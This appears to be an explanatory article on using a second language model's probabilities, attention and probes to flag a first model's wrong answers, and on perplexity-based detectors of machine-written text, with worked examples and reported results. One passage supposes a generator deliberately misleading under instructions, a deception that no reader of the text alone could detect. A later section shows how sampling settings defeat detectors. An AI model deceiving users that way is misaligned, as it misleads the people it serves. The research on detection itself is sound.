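# When one model's internals can judge another model's outputs

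## What happens when one model reads another model's text?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot produces its answers by repeating this computation. The model can also run the computation on text that already exists, including text written by another model, and researchers can record the numbers inside the network as it runs. Some researchers use these recordings to flag wrong answers, lies, and claims that a source document does not support.

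The generator is the model that wrote the text, and the reader is the model that processes it afterwards. Papers also use "observer", "verifier" and "proxy analyzer" for the reader. A replay is feeding the finished text through the reader, which writes nothing during the process.

Much of the appeal of using a second model as the reader is practical. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained numbers that define the network, from closed models, which outsiders can reach only through an app or a programming interface. Outsiders can't record what happens inside a closed generator, but anyone with the hardware can copy its answer into an open-weight reader and record what happens there.

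### From text to numbers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a model reads "so long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", and the rest to other tokens. To write, a model picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the token after that.

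In a replay, the reader model predicts each next token but doesn't pick any itself. The mathematician Claude Shannon devised a similar game, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after each guess. In a replay, the hidden passage is the generator's answer, and each guess is a full set of probabilities. The researcher looks up the probability the reader gave to the token that actually came next.

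To compute those probabilities, the network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer has two main steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds up their vectors in proportion to those weights. The feedforward step then transforms each position separately. Both steps add their output to the token's running vector, called the "residual stream". The vectors at any stage are the model's activations. After the last layer, the network converts each position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. This whole computation is called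 a forward pass.

The attention weights themselves come from a comparison. At position i the network computes a "query" vector q, and at each position j up to and including i a "key" vector k. The weight on j is the softmax of

q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads" with their own learned parameters. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the readers that Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, use, has 28 layers of 28 heads, so every token in a replay comes with 784 sets of attention weights.

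In models of this type, no position can use information from later ones, because predicting the next token during training would be trivial if the model could look ahead. So if a source document and a question come before the answer in a replay, the reader's activations on the document and question are the same regardless of the answer. Only activations at the answer's tokens or later can depend on the answer. Because the whole text already exists, the network can process all positions at once, so a replay takes a single forward pass, whereas writing the same answer took one pass per token.

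### One wrong date, four measurements

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) illustrate the idea with the question "What year did the US enter WWII?" Their generator, the open-weight model Llama-3-8B, answers "1942", but the correct year is 1941. They join the question and answer into one string and run it through the reader, Qwen2.5-7B.

Just before the answer begins, the reader has a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose it gives 0.90 to "1941", 0.05 to "1942" and 0.05 to "1939". (These figures are only for the arithmetic, and they treat a year as one token. With a tokenizer that splits years into digits, most of the surprise would fall on the final "2".)

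The simplest measurement is the probability of the token that came, here 0.05. Researchers usually take its negative logarithm, about 3.0, and call that the token's surprise. Averaging the surprise over all T tokens of an answer and undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | everything before it) )

The perplexity of the one-token answer "1942" is 1/0.05, or 20, while that of "1941" would be 1.1. Gorbett and Jana call this cross-model perplexity when a second model computes it. Because perplexity averages over tokens, one wrong token raises it less in a longer answer. If the same wrong year appears in a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the correct sentence.

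Entropy measures how spread out the reader's probabilities are, whichever token actually follows:

entropy = −Σ p · log p, summed over the whole vocabulary

In the example, the entropy is about 0.39, which is low because "1941" gets nearly all the probability. A weaker reader might spread its probability evenly over twenty years, including "1942". It would also give "1942" a probability of 0.05, so the perplexity would again be 20, but the entropy would be 3.0. Perplexity alone cannot distinguish a reader that strongly favours a different answer from one that favours none.

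The same pass also yields the attention weights, which are more interesting when a source document comes first, such as a history page with the date of the declaration of war. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier method, Lookback Lens, summarises these weights. For each attention head, it divides the average weight on the source's tokens by the sum of that average and the average weight on the answer's earlier tokens. With averages of 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.75. A low ratio means that the head attended mainly to the answer's earlier tokens. Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to two opposed papers from 2019. A detector can partly avoid this dispute because it only needs the weights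 to differ between good and bad answers.

That leaves the activations, which are one vector per token per layer, each a few thousand numbers long. Singh and colleagues reduce some of them to simple summaries, such as the vector's magnitude at each layer. The alternative is to keep the whole vector and train a probe to find the pattern.

### Training a probe and scoring it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Barez and colleagues describe its early use on questions of grammar, where researchers asked whether they could extract a word's syntactic category, or a sentence's length, from a given layer. To build one for wrong answers, a researcher collects a few thousand answers with labels, replays each through the reader and saves a vector h from one layer. O'Neill and colleagues save the vector at the final full stop, where the network has had the whole text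 to draw on. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, average over all the tokens of the answer instead. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and an offset b such that

probability of "wrong" = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

comes out high for the wrong answers and low for the right ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a text lies. The reader itself does not change; training adjusts only w and b.

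A probe can easily memorise its training examples when each one contains thousands of numbers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, which will fit its training data perfectly even if the inputs have no real relationship to the labels. The researchers use two safeguards that are typical of careful work. First, they divide the data into five parts and score each part with a probe that never trained on it. Then they repeat the entire procedure with shuffled labels 200 times per layer to measure what scores it produces by chance.

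A probe can pass the shuffle test by learning surface features of the text, for example if the wrong answers in a dataset happen to be longer or to contain more names. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore adds a control trained only on short runs of characters from the text, without the activations. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues more generally that a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. This control seems to matter most when one model reads another's text, because everything in the reader's activations comes from that text and the reader's own training, and the probe may have found no more than a word count would. A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since it shows only that the property could not be read linearly at that layer and position.

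*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also warns that a successful probe shows a correlation, and that the model may not use the information the probe finds. This is a serious problem for explaining how the reader model works. It is less serious for sorting good answers from bad, provided the correlation holds on new material, so the choice of test data matters. Rathmayr and colleagues, for instance, run checks that exclude from training either a whole generator or every prompt in the test set.

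Papers score detectors with different metrics, which are not interchangeable. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, its false-positive rate is 10% (90 of 900 right answers). Its recall, the share of wrong answers it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 47% (80 of 170). Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.59. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would flag 8 wrong answers and 99 right ones, and its F1 would fall to 0.14.

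All of these depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag, but AUROC does not. It summarises a curve that plots the false-positive rate against the true-positive rate (another name for recall) across a range of thresholds, as the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* explains. Google's *roc and auc* describes AUROC more intuitively as the chance that a random positive case, here a wrong answer, scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the signal carries information but ranks cases in the wrong direction. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor F1, either because the threshold is badly placed or because wrong answers are rare.

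### Three set-ups that look alike

A researcher who wants to know whether "1942" is wrong could measure the generator itself, by checking how spread out Llama's probabilities were when it wrote the date or by running a probe on its activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also measures the generator, but to spot high-stakes conversations. The model is already answering users, so its activations are available without extra computation. This approach requires access to the generator's internals, and a probe trained on one generator does not carry over to another. Gorbett and Jana also object in principle to relying on a generator's own uncertainty, because a model has low entropy whenever it is confident, even if it is wrong.

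The model reading a text can also be the one that wrote it. It then computes the same activations as when it wrote the text, apart from rounding, as long as the weights and the preceding text are the same. If it wrote from hidden instructions or private notes and they are missing when it rereads the text, the activations will differ.

The 1942 example measures a reader separate from the generator. Because the probe is applied to the reader's internals, one probe can score text from many generators, including models that are closed or no longer exist.

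A researcher can also ask a second model, "Is this answer correct?", and use its reply. Researchers often skip the written reply and record the probability of the word "Yes", as Rathmayr and colleagues do to compare it with their probe on the same model. This is easy to confuse with measuring a reader, because both take one forward pass. But the probability is still a verdict, since the input contains a question about the answer and the number reflects how the model would respond to that question. Perplexity and middle-layer probes need no such question, and their results can disagree with the verdict even when both come from the same model.

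### What the signal might reflect

Suppose a reader's numbers do separate good answers from bad ones. Several quite different things could be responsible.

The answer may conflict with a source. If the answer gives 1942 and the history page above the question gives 1941, the mismatch is in the input, where attention can detect it. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish statements that contradict the source from statements that add something that can't be checked against it. Both are unsupported, which is different from being false. If the page wrongly gave 1942, the answer would match its source and still be wrong.

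Without a source, the text can conflict only with what the reader learned in training. That helps when the reader learned the right date. A reader that learned the same mistake as the generator would show no surprise at "1942" and might show some at "1941".

A probe can score well at finding errors by learning only how hard the question is, since models get hard questions wrong more often. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes on activations from before the model starts its answer, to predict the question's difficulty and whether the model will succeed. One way to check whether a probe has learned only difficulty is to give the reading model the same question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so that difficulty stays the same.

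Odd wording also raises surprise. "The penultimate month of 1941 plus one" is a correct answer to a question about the date, but almost any reader would give it a tiny probability. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that perplexity can penalise the phrasing when the content is fine, and they consider entropy less prone to this problem.

The last candidate is the author's intention, but the reader receives only the text. Suppose Llama wrote "1942" because it had instructions to mislead. The question and answer would be identical to those in the honest mistake, and so would every probability, attention weight and activation in the reader. This sets a formal limit on what any reader can learn about the generator, because intention can affect the measurements only if it affects the text. A longer transcript might contain evidence of intention, for instance if the model gives one person the correct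 date and then tells another 1942.

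## Can a second model's surprise reveal a first model's mistakes?

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of error detection in closed models, warns that a generator's own token probabilities can miss the errors it makes with consistent confidence. The hope is that a second model will not share those errors.

### Two scores from one replay

Gorbett and Jana compute two scores. Cross-model perplexity is the exponential of the reader's average surprise at the generator's answer. Cross-model entropy averages the reader's entropy over the answer's T tokens:

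cross-model entropy = (1/T) · Σ_t H_t

where H_t is the entropy of the reader's probabilities for the token at position t. At every position the reader predicts from the generator's actual earlier tokens, including any wrong ones, which turns out to matter for long answers.

Suppose the reader gives the three tokens of a hypothetical answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0072, the cube root of that is about 0.19, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of the cube root, about 5.2. If the last probability were 0.7 instead, the perplexity would be about 1.26.

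Neither score requires training or labelled answers, but choosing a sensible threshold for raising flags would probably require some labels.

### Tests on quiz questions and arithmetic

Gorbett and Jana used seven open-weight models from five families, all small by current standards, ranging from Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters to Llama-3 with 8 billion. They formed ordered pairs, with one model as the generator and the other as the reader, and ran up to 2,000 questions each from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (short factual questions), and GSM8K (multi-step school arithmetic problems). They ran TriviaQA twice, with and without a passage to consult. For comparison, they computed the generator's own entropy and perplexity on the same answers.

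Their mean AUROCs for picking out wrong answers, over 14 or 15 pairs per test, were:

| Test | Generator's own entropy | Generator's own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

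The second model helps on MMLU, where cross-model perplexity beats the generator's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. The most striking result is for OLMo-7B, whose own entropy barely predicts its errors (0.503), while Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on OLMo's answers scores 0.896. For another pair, Gorbett and Jana sorted the answers into fifths by cross-model perplexity, and accuracy differed by 74 percentage points between the least and most surprising fifths. Sorting by the generator's entropy gave a difference of 23 points.

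MMLU is an unusually easy case, though, because the answer is a single letter, which can be written only one way. The letter's cross-model perplexity is one over the probability that the reader gives it, so the replay amounts to finding out how the reader would have answered the question. A free-text answer usually spans many tokens and can be worded in many ways, so its perplexity also depends on the wording.

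On GSM8K the gain over the generator's entropy is only about 0.04. Answers run to 256 tokens, so a single wrong step adds little to the average surprise. Gorbett and Jana tried scoring only the final number on eight pairs, but the mean AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.618, probably because the reader has already processed the faulty working. After "12 + 7 = 21, so the answer is", the token "21" is hardly surprising. The result varies a lot by pair, though, and for OLMo read by Qwen, scoring only the final number did better (0.854 against 0.748).

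On TriviaQA, using a second model has little or no advantage. Without the passage, the generator's own entropy has the highest mean of the four signals. With the passage, cross-model entropy leads by 0.011, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence with 14 pairs.

Gorbett and Jana also tested the scores for routing, which sends the most suspicious questions to the stronger model and keeps the weaker model's answers to the rest. They measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that routing recovers, averaged over every possible number of questions sent. Choosing at random would recover 0.5 by their formula. Cross-model perplexity recovered 0.803 on MMLU and 0.628 on GSM8K, compared with 0.546 and 0.583 for the generator's entropy.

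### Shared ignorance, wording and weak readers

Cross-model perplexity scores lowest, with an AUROC of 0.42, when Qwen2.5-7B reads Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA with the passage provided. Qwen's perplexity tended to be slightly higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847 on the same answers. The two models are almost equally accurate (64% and 65%), and Gorbett and Jana conclude that the signal disappears when the reading model shares the generating model's failures.

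That can't be the whole explanation. OLMo read by Qwen scores only 0.466 on the same test, although Qwen is 13 points more accurate. In both cases the generator's own perplexity also ranks the answers backwards, at 0.301 for Mistral and 0.429 for OLMo, while cross-model entropy still works well, at 0.766 and 0.843. This looks more like an effect of wording. For example, the generators could write at most eight tokens, so an answer that started by restating the question might have run out of room, leaving it wrong but made of very predictable words. Gorbett and Jana don't test this.

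They find that cross-model perplexity works better on TriviaQA with the passage when the reader is much more accurate than the generator (a correlation of 0.63, p = 0.03). Pairs with a large accuracy gap have a mean AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. They find no significant correlation on MMLU or GSM8K. They suggest that a reader of the same size from a different family is good enough on MMLU, because different families make different confident mistakes. Studies of shared errors examine that claim directly.

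The individual MMLU results could also have a simpler explanation: the reader's own accuracy may matter more than its lead over the generator. Every pair scores at least 0.69 when Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B is the reader, and no pair scores above 0.59 with any of the three less accurate readers. Five readers are too few to be sure.

Unexpected wording can also give a right answer a high perplexity, and this effect could be large. On Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers, Qwen's mean cross-model perplexity is about 46,000 when only Llama is wrong, but still 97 when both models are right. Either Qwen often assigns more probability to a different form of the correct answer, or a few extreme cases dominate the mean.

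Perhaps the most important limitation is that the experiment includes no reader less accurate than its generator. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this and expect the signal to weaken as the reader's accuracy advantage shrinks or reverses. Anyone checking the strongest closed models with an open-weight reader will often be relying on a less accurate reader, a case the experiment didn't test.

### Asking the reader instead

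Two more obvious ways to use a second model are to ask it whether the answer is correct and measure the probability it gives to "Yes", or to have it answer the question itself and check whether the two answers match. Gorbett and Jana tested both methods on the pairs where the reader is more than five points more accurate, so the means for their own scores differ slightly from those above.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
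|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Reader answers for itself | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Having the reader answer the question itself works best on all four tests. The margin is tiny on MMLU, as expected, because a replay of a single letter already contains the reader's answer. It is very large on GSM8K, because a reader that works through the problem from the start isn't misled by the generator's mistakes, and most of these readers are good at school arithmetic.

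Writing out a solution takes up to 256 forward passes here, instead of one for perplexity. Comparing answers also works only when they are short enough to match, which rules out a biography or a report. But for checking a weaker model's arithmetic, these results give little reason to use perplexity unless computing time is very tight.

The verdict, by contrast, is close to chance on three of the tests, and its GSM8K score is unstable. A separate run on eight pairs gave a mean of 0.463 instead of 0.603, and the score for the pair of Llama-1B and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.643 to 0.463, so the result evidently depends heavily on something in the set-up.

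Larger readers give better verdicts. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) used open-weight readers to check the actions of AI agents, which are models that write code or call other software. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems by a closed agent, a large reader's probability of "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. They also compared the probability behind Qwen3-32B's verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100 that the same model wrote out. The probability scored 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of six datasets. So the near-chance verdicts in Gorbett and Jana's experiment probably reflect their small readers more than any general weakness in asking a model for a verdict.

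### Surrogate confidence never looks at the answer

An earlier method, easily mistaken for a replay, also uses one model's probabilities to judge another's answers. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) wanted confidence scores for GPT-4, but OpenAI did not let outsiders see the model's probabilities. They could ask GPT-4 to state its confidence along with its answer. Alternatively, they put the same question to Llama 2, an open-weight model, and used the probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer.

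The AUC reported for this result is the area under the coverage-accuracy curve, not the AUROC. It is a system's accuracy on the questions it keeps when it drops those it is least confident about, averaged over every possible share kept. Suppose a system answers three of four questions correctly and its confidence score ranks the wrong answer last. Its accuracy is 1, 1, 1 and 0.75 as it keeps one, two, three and four answers, so its AUC is 0.94. Random scores would give an average of 0.75, which is the system's accuracy on all four questions. A more accurate model therefore has a higher baseline AUC, however poor its confidence scores are.

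GPT-4's accuracy was 73.5% across 12 question-answering datasets. Its stated confidence gave an AUC of 80.5%, and Llama 2's confidence raised this to 82.1%. AUROC rose even less, from 0.650 to 0.657. GPT-3.5's AUC rose far more, from 59.0% to 72.1%, because its stated confidence was nearly useless.

Llama 2 never receives GPT-4's answer in this method, so the score would be the same whether GPT-4 chose B or C. Surrogate confidence therefore could do no better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. It measures the question's difficulty, and it works because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Shrivastava and colleagues support this explanation by comparing which questions the models got right. GPT-4's successes had a correlation of 0.39 with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the better surrogate, and only 0.19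 with those of the 13-billion-parameter version.

Part of the benefit comes simply from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half the questions, so its scores could not rank those answers against each other. Llama 2's probabilities are almost all different. Mixing in just 0.1% of Llama 2's confidence, only enough to break ties, raised the AUC to 83.0%, and the best mixture reached 83.4%.

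The method shows that a weaker model's probabilities can carry some information about a stronger model's errors, but it provides no evidence that the weaker model can recognise those errors.

### The biographies of 2023

One baseline in *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied a reader's logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities) to another model's answer. Three years later, Gorbett and Jana wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had done this. They cite *SelfCheckGPT*, but only for its main method, which draws extra answers from the generator and checks whether they agree.

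Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences for accuracy. Because outsiders could see only limited probabilities from GPT-3 and none from ChatGPT, the researchers also ran the passages through "proxy" models such as LLaMA and computed each sentence's average surprise and average entropy. The average surprise is the logarithm of cross-model perplexity, so both rank sentences in the same order. The average entropy differs from Gorbett and Jana's only by a rescaling.

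The surprise of LLaMA-30B, the best proxy, was barely better than random at identifying GPT-3's inaccurate sentences. It scored 75.43 out of 100 on area under the precision-recall curve, where random scores get 72.96, the percentage of sentences that are inaccurate. LLaMA-30B's entropy did better, at 80.80, and GPT-3's own average surprise scored 83.21. The best version of the main method, which compares each sentence with 20 more passages from GPT-3, scored 93.42.

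With weaker proxies, surprise did worse than random at detecting mistakes. OPT-30B scored 67.70, GPT-NeoX-20B 69.00 and GPT-J-6B 67.51. For whole passages, OPT-30B's average surprise had a correlation of −0.32 with the human inaccuracy ratings, so it tended to be higher on more accurate passages. Manakul and colleagues think the reason is style, since an ordinary word can have a low probability if the proxy would have written the passage differently. Another possibility is that accurate biographies contain more specific names and dates, which are hard to predict for a proxy that hasn't learned them, while invented biographies tend to be bland. Either explanation would make surprise unreliable when the proxy is weaker than the generator, the case that Gorbett and Jana left open.

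The difference from MMLU also makes sense, because a sentence in a biography could continue in many acceptable ways, and most of the reader's surprise comes from which one the generator happened to produce.

### Removing the surprise that has nothing to do with truth

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, attributed the poor results to the scoring and tried to fix it. They ran the same GPT-3 passages through 22 proxy models. They started by scoring each token as the sum of its surprise and a rescaled entropy, then changed the score in several steps.

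First, they averaged over only the names, dates and other nouns, where most factual errors occur. Then they dealt with errors that repeat. In one passage GPT-3 claims that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Olympics, which is false. The first "2012" has a low probability, but when the claim returns two sentences later the proxy gives it a high one, because the text has already stated it. Zhang and colleagues therefore pass suspicion forward along the attention weights. The adjusted score ĥ of keyword i is

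ĥ_i = h_i + γ · Σ_j w_ij · ĥ_j

where h_i is its original score, w_ij is the share of its attention to earlier keywords that goes to keyword j, and γ is a discount, usually 0.9. With invented numbers, if the first "2012" scores 10 and the second scores 0.5 but directs 80% of that attention to the first, the second rises to at least 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.7. In a real case, GPT-3 repeated a sentence about an Indian politician with the year changed from 1951 to 1952, and the adjustment raised the repeated sentence's score from 1.36 to 53.53.

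The opposite problem occurs when the proxy gives a true statement a low probability. After "Caquatto was born in", it gives "1992" a low probability because a place could also come next. A person checking the date would compare it only with other dates. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues insert a label such as "DATE" before each name or date, so that the proxy gives most of its probability to tokens of that type. If "1992" had a probability of 0.05 and all dates together had 0.08, its share among dates would be about 0.63. A last correction gives rare tokens more weight, since models tend to give them too little probability.

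With LLaMA-30B, the score on inaccurate sentences rose from 82.07 to 83.01 with keywords only, then to 86.68 with suspicion passed forward, 88.89 with the labels and 89.79 with the correction for rare tokens. The correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.51 to 0.77. LLaMA-7B ended at 84.26, slightly above the score from GPT-3's own average surprise, even though GPT-3 is about 25 times larger.

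A smaller reader can therefore compete with the generator's own probabilities, at least on this dataset. Even with the corrections, though, OPT-1.3B scored 73.84, about the same as random, with a passage-level correlation of 0.01. It probably never learned the facts, which better scoring can't supply. The best scoring choices also seem to depend on the material. On FRANK, a set of news summaries whose errors include wrong verbs and pronouns, looking only at keywords made the results worse, so Zhang and colleagues dropped that step.

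Later work found that locating an error is harder than noticing that a passage contains one. *HalluEntity* (2025) tests five uncertainty scores on text in which each name, date or similar item is labeled. It reports that such scores flag too much and struggle to pick out the false parts. This seriously limits their use for correcting documents.

### When the request contains the answer

Tool calls avoid several of these problems. An agent refunding a shop order, for example, writes a short structured command with slots for values such as the order number. This format leaves little room for style. The right values usually come from the customer's request, so the second model can check them against its input without any prior knowledge of them.

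Zhao and colleagues measure the reader's surprise at these values only. They also subtract what the reader would have expected anyway:

log p(value | everything, including the request) − log p(value | the same input without the request)

Suppose the currency is "USD", with a probability of 0.95 either way. The difference is zero, so a predictable value earns no credit for being predictable. If the correct order number has a probability of 0.9 with the request and 0.0001 without it, the difference is about 9.1. A wrong order number would have a tiny probability in both cases and score near zero. (These numbers are invented.)

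On a benchmark of function calls, this score from Qwen3-32B predicted whether calls by three open-weight agents were correct with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79, beating each agent's own stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28. For two closed agents, scores of this type had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77. Doubling the reader's size did not meaningfully improve plain likelihood scoring, but verdicts did improve with size. These results are the best evidence so far that a reader smaller than the generator can be useful, but on this benchmark the reader mostly has to check one part of its input against another.

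Zhao and colleagues report that their method failed on one benchmark. Most of the errors there were omissions, where the agent should have taken an action and didn't. A replay assigns probabilities only to tokens in the text, so it assigns none to a missing action.

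## What do perplexity-based detectors of machine-written text measure?

Teachers, publishers and social media companies often want to know whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, can give a clue, because text from a model usually has lower perplexity than text from a person. The model used to compute perplexity doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, suggest that this is because modern models have nearly identical components and were probably trained on much of the same web text.

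### The capybara astrophysicist

Plain perplexity depends heavily on the topic. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but a detector gets only the answer, and "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together. The text's log-perplexity under Falcon, the model they used to score it, was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. A detector that used only perplexity would have classified it as human-written.

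Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two closely related readers, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version with further training to follow instructions. The score is a ratio:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

log-perplexity = −(1/L) · Σ_i log q(x_i)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) · Σ_i Σ_v p(v) · log q(v)

L is the number of tokens, x_i is the token at position i, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. At each position, q is the probability from Falcon-7B-Instruct and p the probability from Falcon-7B, both given the text so far. The top of the ratio is the Instruct model's average surprise at the actual text. The bottom is the average surprise it would have if Falcon-7B had picked each token. (Despite the name, this is a different quantity from Gorbett and Jana's cross-model perplexity.)

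In an invented example from the capybara story, q gives 0.2 to "telescopes" and 0.02 to each of forty other words, while p gives "telescopes" 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 among the others. If the next word is "telescopes", the surprise is 1.61. The expected surprise is 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.7 × 3.91, or 3.22, so the ratio is 0.50. In a more predictable sentence, q gives 0.8 to "the" and 0.2 to "a", while p gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If the next word is "a", the surprise is again 1.61, but the expected surprise is only 0.36, so the ratio is 4.4. Perplexity is the same in both cases, but under the ratio the first is typical of a machine and the second of a person. For a whole text, the method averages the surprise and the expected surprise over all tokens, then divides the first average by the second.

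The real capybara text scored 0.73. Hans and colleagues classify anything below 0.901 as machine-written, so Binoculars got it right.

The formula also shows when the method should fail. Suppose the two readers were identical and a generator drew every token at random from their probabilities. The top and bottom of the ratio would be equal on average, and the score would be about 1, which is also roughly the average for human text. So Binoculars works only if generators pick likely tokens more often than random sampling from the readers' probabilities would.

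### Curvature, and the first results

An alternative approach compares a text with close variants of itself. In the method that Mitchell, Lee and colleagues introduced in *DetectGPT* (2023), one model makes about a hundred slightly altered copies of the text, and a reader computes the log-probability of each. The score is the original's log-probability minus the average for the copies. Small changes usually make machine text less probable, as if the original sat on top of a hill, and "curvature" refers to this shape. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoid the rewriting. The reader's probabilities already cover every alternative token at each position, so they compute

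d = (log p(text) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability that randomly drawn alternatives would get. Machine text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0. With a single reader, μ is minus the total entropy, so the method subtracts an expected surprise where Binoculars divides by one. The correction matters a great deal. When the reader was also the generator, probability alone had an AUROC of 0.868 and entropy alone 0.505, but their combination reached 0.989. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, with other models as readers, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.934 and DetectGPT 0.723, and the new method ran about 340 times faster.

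In 2024, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without training on ChatGPT's output. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays by people learning English. An earlier study had found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of such writers' essays. In languages that Falcon handles poorly, such as Urdu, Binoculars missed much of the machine text but rarely flagged human text.

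### A small change of settings

Generators rarely use their probabilities unchanged. The most common adjustment is temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two options at 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Another adjustment, the repetition penalty, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

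In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) used Llama-3.2-3B to write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 settings. To give the detectors the best possible conditions, they scored the texts with the generator itself and its Instruct version.

| Setting | Average perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
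| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,049 | 0.006 | 0.261 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |

The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3. Where Binoculars has an AUROC near zero, it still separates the two groups almost perfectly but reverses the labels, because the machine text is now far more surprising than the human text. Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold for very high scores would fix this. The repetition penalty causes a worse problem for Fast-DetectGPT, whose scores for human and machine text overlap almost completely.

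Text at the higher temperatures is often nonsense, so it would hardly fool a human reader. Settings that produce a human-like variety of words are a more realistic problem. On three of the settings closest to human writing in this respect, Binoculars scored 0.77, 0.87 and 0.92. Those scores are still good enough for ranking texts, but probably not for accusing a student of cheating.

### Short posts, rewrites and newer detectors

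Short texts give these methods few tokens to average over. The machine texts in *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) are social media posts about disasters, written by a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on such posts. With readers from five model families, Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.417 to 0.492 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.421 to 0.517. With thresholds set on posts about other disasters, aiming to flag at most 5% of human posts, neither method caught more than 3.3% of the machine posts. Length can't be the only reason for these results, because the fine-tuning also taught the generator to imitate the style of real posts. Readers from the Qwen family did worst, even though a Qwen model had written the posts.

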